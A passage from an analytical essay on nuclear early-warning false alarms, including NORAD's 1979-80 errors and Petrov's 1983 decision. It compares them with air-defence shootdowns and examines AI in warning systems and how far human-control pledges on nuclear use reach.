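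The senators asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that came while they were still looking for the cause of stray data. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, raised a related problem, according to the National Security Archive's summary. He suggested that officials might have gone much further if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Such a coincidence was quite possible. If the chip had failed during the Soviet exercise in March, officers checking the sensors for reassurance would have found real missiles in the air.

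GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the later testimony, reports that false events were still occurring.

### The Soviet and Russian chain

Much less is known about the Soviet system. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) reconstructs it mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because there are almost no documents.

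The early-warning system generated an alarm and graded it, for instance as "a single target" or "a massive launch". The command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces may have had to confirm the alarm before it reached the General Staff, though the system may have sent the most serious alarms there directly. The General Staff's duty officer then set up a conference call that probably included the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

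If they agreed, they could send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The command made them able to, but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to retaliate.

The Soviet Union had less warning time than the United States because it had no radars far from its own borders. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimated that its radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes. They wrote that the satellites it added in the early 1980s were meant to extend this to about 30. In his later paper, Podvig argues that the satellites couldn't add any time for decisions, which makes sense if leaders would not have acted on a satellite report until the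 radars had confirmed it.

Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably survived, although he says it may now differ in some respects. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has also mentioned using nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data about a missile launch.

### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the new Soviet satellites signalled a missile launch from an American base in Montana, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the satellite centre south of Moscow. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he had ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real and decided it was not.

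Petrov's main reason was that he expected an American attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Podvig adds that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launches. Russia Matters reports that he also relied on the ground radars, which showed nothing. But if the radars gave only 15 minutes' warning of a flight that lasted about 30, they couldn't have detected a real missile until around 15 minutes after launch, so a blank radar screen within his ten minutes was no evidence either way.

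Petrov therefore had one kind of sensor and a good guess about American strategy. He reached the right conclusion because the false attack was so small. The simulated attack at NORAD four years earlier had looked exactly like the war he was expecting, and by the same reasoning he would have concluded that it was real.

Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite, the missile field and the sun were almost in line, and high clouds could have reflected the light into the infrared sensor. They call this a guess, but it fits a later change: the following year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

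The popular version of the story is that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. There are several reasons to doubt that his decision mattered so much:

- The alarm may have gone to the General Staff without him. Russia Matters says that it did. Forden and colleagues say only that it might have, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information.
- Several levels of command stood above his centre, and any of them could have questioned five missiles.
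- If everyone had believed the alarm, the likely next step was the preliminary command. On Podvig's account the Soviet leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions, which would never have come.
- The story became public only in the early 1990s, and much of it depends on Petrov's own memory.

His judgement was still good. He could not have known how the General Staff would react, and a preliminary command in such a tense year would have been dangerous in itself. He said in 2004 that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

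Petrov's commander praised him at first, but investigators then pressed him for failing to record events as they happened. He believed they wanted a scapegoat so that nobody would have to blame the designers of a system that had gone into service too early. An officer who watched this would have learned that contradicting the machine was risky even when he was right.

### What is confirmed about AI in 2026

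The public evidence for AI in missile warning is about development and plans. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, describes today's American early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what they detect. She reports two projects:

- The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss.
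- In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude.

Neither shows that such software now helps officers to decide whether a nuclear warning is real, and no official statement seems to say so.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis and decision support, and could therefore affect how leaders interpret warnings. This is plausible, since the same intelligence often serves both conventional and nuclear commanders. But the paper's examples of AI in use come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so its claim about warning centres is more a forecast than an observation.

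Agahi also describes proposals to use AI to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and to detect faulty sensors from unusual readings. The first improves on an old method, since satellites already made such comparisons in 1980. The second would not have caught the problem behind the June 1980 alarms, because the sensors were working and the failed chip was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's results.

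The plan to combine data matters more for the people in the chain. In 1979 and 1980 officers could reject false warnings of attack because they could compare the output of NORAD's computers with separate reports from the sensors. Software that merged everything into a single assessment might well be right more often than either source. But unless officers could still see the sensors' own reports, they would have nothing to check the assessment against when it was wrong.

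## Which of these failures could recur in nuclear warning, and what launch pledges cover

Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the officers who rejected NORAD's false warnings in 1979 and 1980 had a second source of data and several minutes to consult it. Other conditions in nuclear warning look no better than those in air defence, and a few look worse. A leader could approve a wrong machine assessment, as the Patriot crews did, or a human summary that no longer matches correct data, as Rogers did.

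### Eight conditions compared

| Condition | The shootdowns | Nuclear warning | The nuclear case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a minute to decide on the Vincennes, by Crist's estimate; about a minute or less for the Tornado, by most accounts | Up to 30 minutes for a distant missile, as few as 3 for one launched near the coast | Safer for distant launches, no better for close ones |
| Independent sensors | None for the Tornado's attackers; two radars with the same software at Karbala | Infrared satellites and ground radars | Safer |
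| What the approver sees | A symbol or tag on a screen, and spoken reports | Officers see sensor data, but the president hears a summary | Worse for the leader |
| Expectation in a crisis | Crews expected an attack | Low in peacetime | Unknown |
| Base rate of real attacks | Nine Iraqi missiles among millions of sightings of friendly aircraft | No real attack so far | Worse for anyone who simply believes the screen |
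| People who must agree | One or two | Several can stop a warning, but one can order a launch | Safer if they judge separately |
| Cost of waiting | Possibly the ship or the battery | Possibly land-based missiles and command posts | Safer for a country with submarines at sea |
| Practice on real events | Very little | Many false warnings, no real attack | Unknown |

A distant missile gives far more warning than an aircraft closing on a ship, but everyone in the chain has to share the time. Gates's figure of three to seven minutes for the president is close to the three minutes and 40 seconds that Rogers had between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Rogers couldn't put off his decision, because the aircraft kept coming. The president's deadline is partly a choice, because a leader willing to wait until warheads land doesn't have to decide while they are in flight.

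Satellites and radars should rarely make the same mistake, but together they can only confirm that a missile is in the air. In March 1980 the Soviet missiles were real, and the officers had to work out where they were going. Agahi similarly argues that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that AI software may lack.

A president responding to a nuclear warning would have a worse view of the evidence than Rogers or the Patriot crews had. The Patriot crews could see a track, and Rogers had Golf Whiskey's readout beside him. The president would be more like Admiral Less, who approved an engagement on a description he could not check.

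How much to believe a warning depends on how likely an attack was before the warning arrived. Suppose the chance of an attack in a calm year is 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure). The four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980 come to about 2.7 a year, so a new one would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of being about a real attack. Now suppose the chance of an attack in a crisis week is 5%. False alarms at the old rate would produce about 0.05 conferences that week, so a new conference would have about an even chance of being about a real attack.

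Leaders would have to guess that 5%. If the true figure were 0.5%, the warning would have about a 9% chance of being real, but they would treat it as having a 50% chance. The crew of the Vincennes made this kind of mistake when they expected an F-14 from an airfield that sent up several times as many airliners. The example also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis, which is doubtful, because both sides would be moving their forces, which would give the sensors more real objects to misread.

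The nuclear case compares best with the shootdowns on the consequences of waiting. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have died if they had waited. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack, so waiting should do it much less harm than a mistaken launch. If a mistaken launch is a hundred times as bad as the extra losses from waiting, launching makes sense only when the warning is more than 99% likely to be right. A leader who fears losing the command posts to the first missiles, as Hart and Goldwater warned could happen, may accept a much lower probability.

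More people handle a nuclear warning than handled either shootdown, and most of them can stop it, but only one person has to approve a launch. In the United States that person is the president. In China it is the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party leader, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Several people on the Vincennes accepted the F-14 label because each thought somebody else had checked it, so extra people help only if they look at different evidence.

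The value of practice is harder to judge. Frequent conferences must have made officers around 1980 good at dismissing ordinary false warnings, but the battalion that shot down White's F/A-18 had also dismissed ordinary false tracks before a convincing one appeared.

### A wrong machine assessment

A leader could approve a wrong machine assessment only if the error got past officers who can check the satellites and radars separately. That seems unlikely with a distant launch and 1980 equipment. It seems more likely with a launch from a nearby submarine, when officers might have to judge before a second sensor had reported, or with software that had already merged the sensors' reports into one answer.

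In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries less about AI with authority over nuclear weapons than about AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. The Tornado case supports this concern, because the crew kept the authority to fire but the software's label made the self-defence rule apply. Nuclear warning has had similar triggers, such as the threat assessment conference that automatically started protective measures in June 1980.

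New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only a few minutes to decide might use an AI tool to compare the military effects and civilian deaths of different nuclear responses more carefully than he could today. This is plausible, but comparing responses would not help him judge whether the warning was true, which is the judgment the Patriot crews got wrong.

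### A summary that drifts from the data

The Vincennes failure could recur even if the warning equipment worked properly. Suppose a satellite reports one launch and the radars find nothing. An officer reports a "possible launch", a White House aide repeats it as a launch, and the national security adviser wakes the president to tell him that a missile is coming. Staff at the warning centre would have the data to correct this, as the operators on the Vincennes had the aircraft's altitude, but the president would not see it.

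NORAD's confidence assessments offer some protection because they require the commander to state, along with the warning, how confident he is in it. Nobody on the Vincennes had to do that, and the word "possible" was lost somewhere between the voice circuit and the tag on the large screen. But a confidence assessment helps only if the aide and the adviser pass it on.

In the American and Soviet false alarms of 1979 to 1983, the errors began in equipment, software or sensors, and people caught them. The public record of nuclear warning therefore includes some experience with machine errors, as in the Patriot shootdowns, but almost none with errors that begin with people, as on the Vincennes. People are also more likely to turn each other's tentative reports into firm ones when they already expect an attack, and none of those alarms came while American and Soviet forces were fighting each other.

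### The report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported an incident that seems to combine the two failures, though it did not involve missile warning. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

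Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the rest of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error.

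The chatbot's mistake resembles Patriot's, since a machine produced a wrong result and a person accepted it. Like the F-14 tag on the Vincennes, the second use of AI put a guess into a format that officers were used to trusting, without adding any evidence.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. He quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She says bad intelligence officers have always left out their doubts, but AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. That fits the story well, but "textbook" is too strong when nobody has reported what the analyst checked.

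The account has serious limits as evidence:

- CNN relied on four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* (2026), neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence originated, made an official statement.
- CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't check one source's description of the report as "entirely false".
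- Nobody knows whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.
- The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion of how China would have reacted.

Keating notes that it is also unclear how officials discovered the error, which matters most for judging human approval. If a routine check caught it, the procedure worked, though very late. If officials caught it only because someone happened to be suspicious, the next false report might go undetected. The officials also had more time than a missile warning allows, because a ship moves slowly and they could call the aircraft back.

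The incident is relevant to nuclear warning mainly because expectations affect how people interpret alarms. A false report that a rival was preparing to attack would raise a leader's estimate of the danger, such as the 5% in the example above, and make the next false alarm more believable. Intelligence warnings about the 4 July weekend had a similar effect on the Vincennes crew.

### Objections to the comparison

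People did catch the nuclear false alarms, which is the best evidence against the comparison with air defence, but there have been few serious ones. If officers accepted one serious false alarm in five, they would still have about a 41% chance of rejecting four in a row (0.8⁴). A failure rate of one in two looks unlikely, since officers would then reject four in a row only 6% of the time. But the record can't show that the rate is low enough for weapons that could kill millions. Conditions also allowed the officers to reject these alarms, because the sensors plainly showed no attack.

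A second objection is that nuclear warning has more checks, and that armed forces are not putting AI into nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers quotes a study which found that nuclear command has for decades used "automation but not autonomy". The public evidence broadly supports this, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also worked with automation without autonomy.

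The Vincennes shootdown can also be used to argue for more automation, since the computers were right and the people were wrong. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar case about the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. Its sources blamed analysts who missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and the article argues that AI would be unlikely to make that error. Keating attributes the strike to outdated data in the targeting system. Both explanations can be true, because people are responsible for keeping such data current.

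This argument is right about the altitude, but it supports giving the decision-maker the measurements rather than a program's verdict. The equivalent in nuclear warning would be to show White House staff the satellite and radar reports alongside the commander's judgement. It is unclear whether they could read those reports under pressure, since even Rogers left his console to the operators.

### What the pledges cover

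Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised some form of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026. Some promises cover more of the process than others.

| Pledge | Key wording | Does it reach the assessment before the decision? |
|---|---|---|
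| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, for actions that count as critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US Congress, defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | No |
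| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Human control and oversight "over command, control and communications systems" | Yes, if these include early warning |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Probably not |
| Trump administration, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Unclear |

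The Biden–Xi statement is the best-known launch pledge and one of the narrowest. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not how a leader comes to believe that an attack is under way. It was the first time the two countries had jointly addressed AI and nuclear arms, but Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow. India took the same position at the United Nations in October 2026, when its delegate said that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

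*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, goes furthest, demanding human control over the nuclear command systems themselves. Member states were concerned that AI could distort the "decision-making environments" around a launch and shorten the time to respond. They urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other states voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

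The resolution never mentions early warning by name. It describes "automation biases" as something that affects training data and algorithm design, whereas the Patriot inquiries found the problem in how the Army trained its crews. A government could follow the resolution closely and still train its officers to trust what the screen shows.

The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained (RSIS, 2026), so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. It is odd that the United States, the United Kingdom and France rejected a text so close to their own 2022 pledge. They may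 have objected to its language on eliminating nuclear weapons or to its request for published doctrines, but the vote doesn't show which.

The newest commitment came out of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) summit, but its terms are unclear. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives two versions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) adds that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

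Bessent's version is wider than the 2024 statement because it covers all major military action, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". "Involved" would describe the analyst who sent out the report on the Chinese ship. Bessent also made the remark in a television interview, which is a poor substitute for a text that both governments have signed.

Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. According to Head Topics' *Trump Xi Putin Issue Peace Declaration at APEC 2026 Summit* (2026), it promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and Putin confirmed that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Two months earlier, Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. These arrangements have no enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

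The shootdowns would have satisfied most of this wording. Rogers controlled the decision to fire, and people handled nearly every step that informed him. The crew that shot down the Tornado also decided to fire and checked the track by IFF first, so it could claim human involvement in "informing" as well. Only the F/A-18 shootdown would clearly have broken the narrow pledges, because the battery was on automatic and the tactical director did not mean to fire.

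### What a pledge would have to specify

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the November issue of its magazine, argues that agreements must turn the broad political principle into "operational safeguards" if human launch authority is to mean anything. The shootdowns and false alarms suggest what some of those safeguards would be:

- Officers who judge a warning can see the satellite and radar reports separately from any combined assessment. The Tornado's attackers had no such second source.
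- Anyone who passes a warning on states how sure its author was and which parts came from software. "Possible F-14" and the report on the ship both lost their doubt on the way up.
- One person has the job of arguing that the warning is false, and can speak to the leader directly. Nobody on the Vincennes had the task of following up the "possible COMAIR" remark.
- Nobody recommends a launch on the evidence of one kind of sensor.
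- Governments test their officers with convincing false warnings and record how often they reject them.

If a nearby submarine launched a missile, waiting for a second sensor under the fourth rule could mean that no order goes out before impact. A government would have to accept that risk beforehand and rely on the forces that survive.

A specific rule, such as requiring officers to see the radar data separately, would also avoid the dispute over how to define "meaningful human control". The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition, so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Russia opposes putting the phrase into any international agreement, arguing that it has no clear legal definition.

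The rules would also have to cover non-nuclear systems. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that the Pentagon's plan to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems could let errors and attacks in one affect the other. A pledge limited to nuclear command would not have covered the report on the Chinese ship, even though a clash over that ship could have led to a nuclear crisis.

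Governments could not easily check that their rivals were following such rules, because no country will let foreign inspectors examine the software in its warning centres. This matters less than it would for a treaty limiting missiles. A country that gives up missiles may be worse off if its rival cheats, but having officers see the sensor data and report their doubts protects a country against its own mistakes, whatever its rival does.
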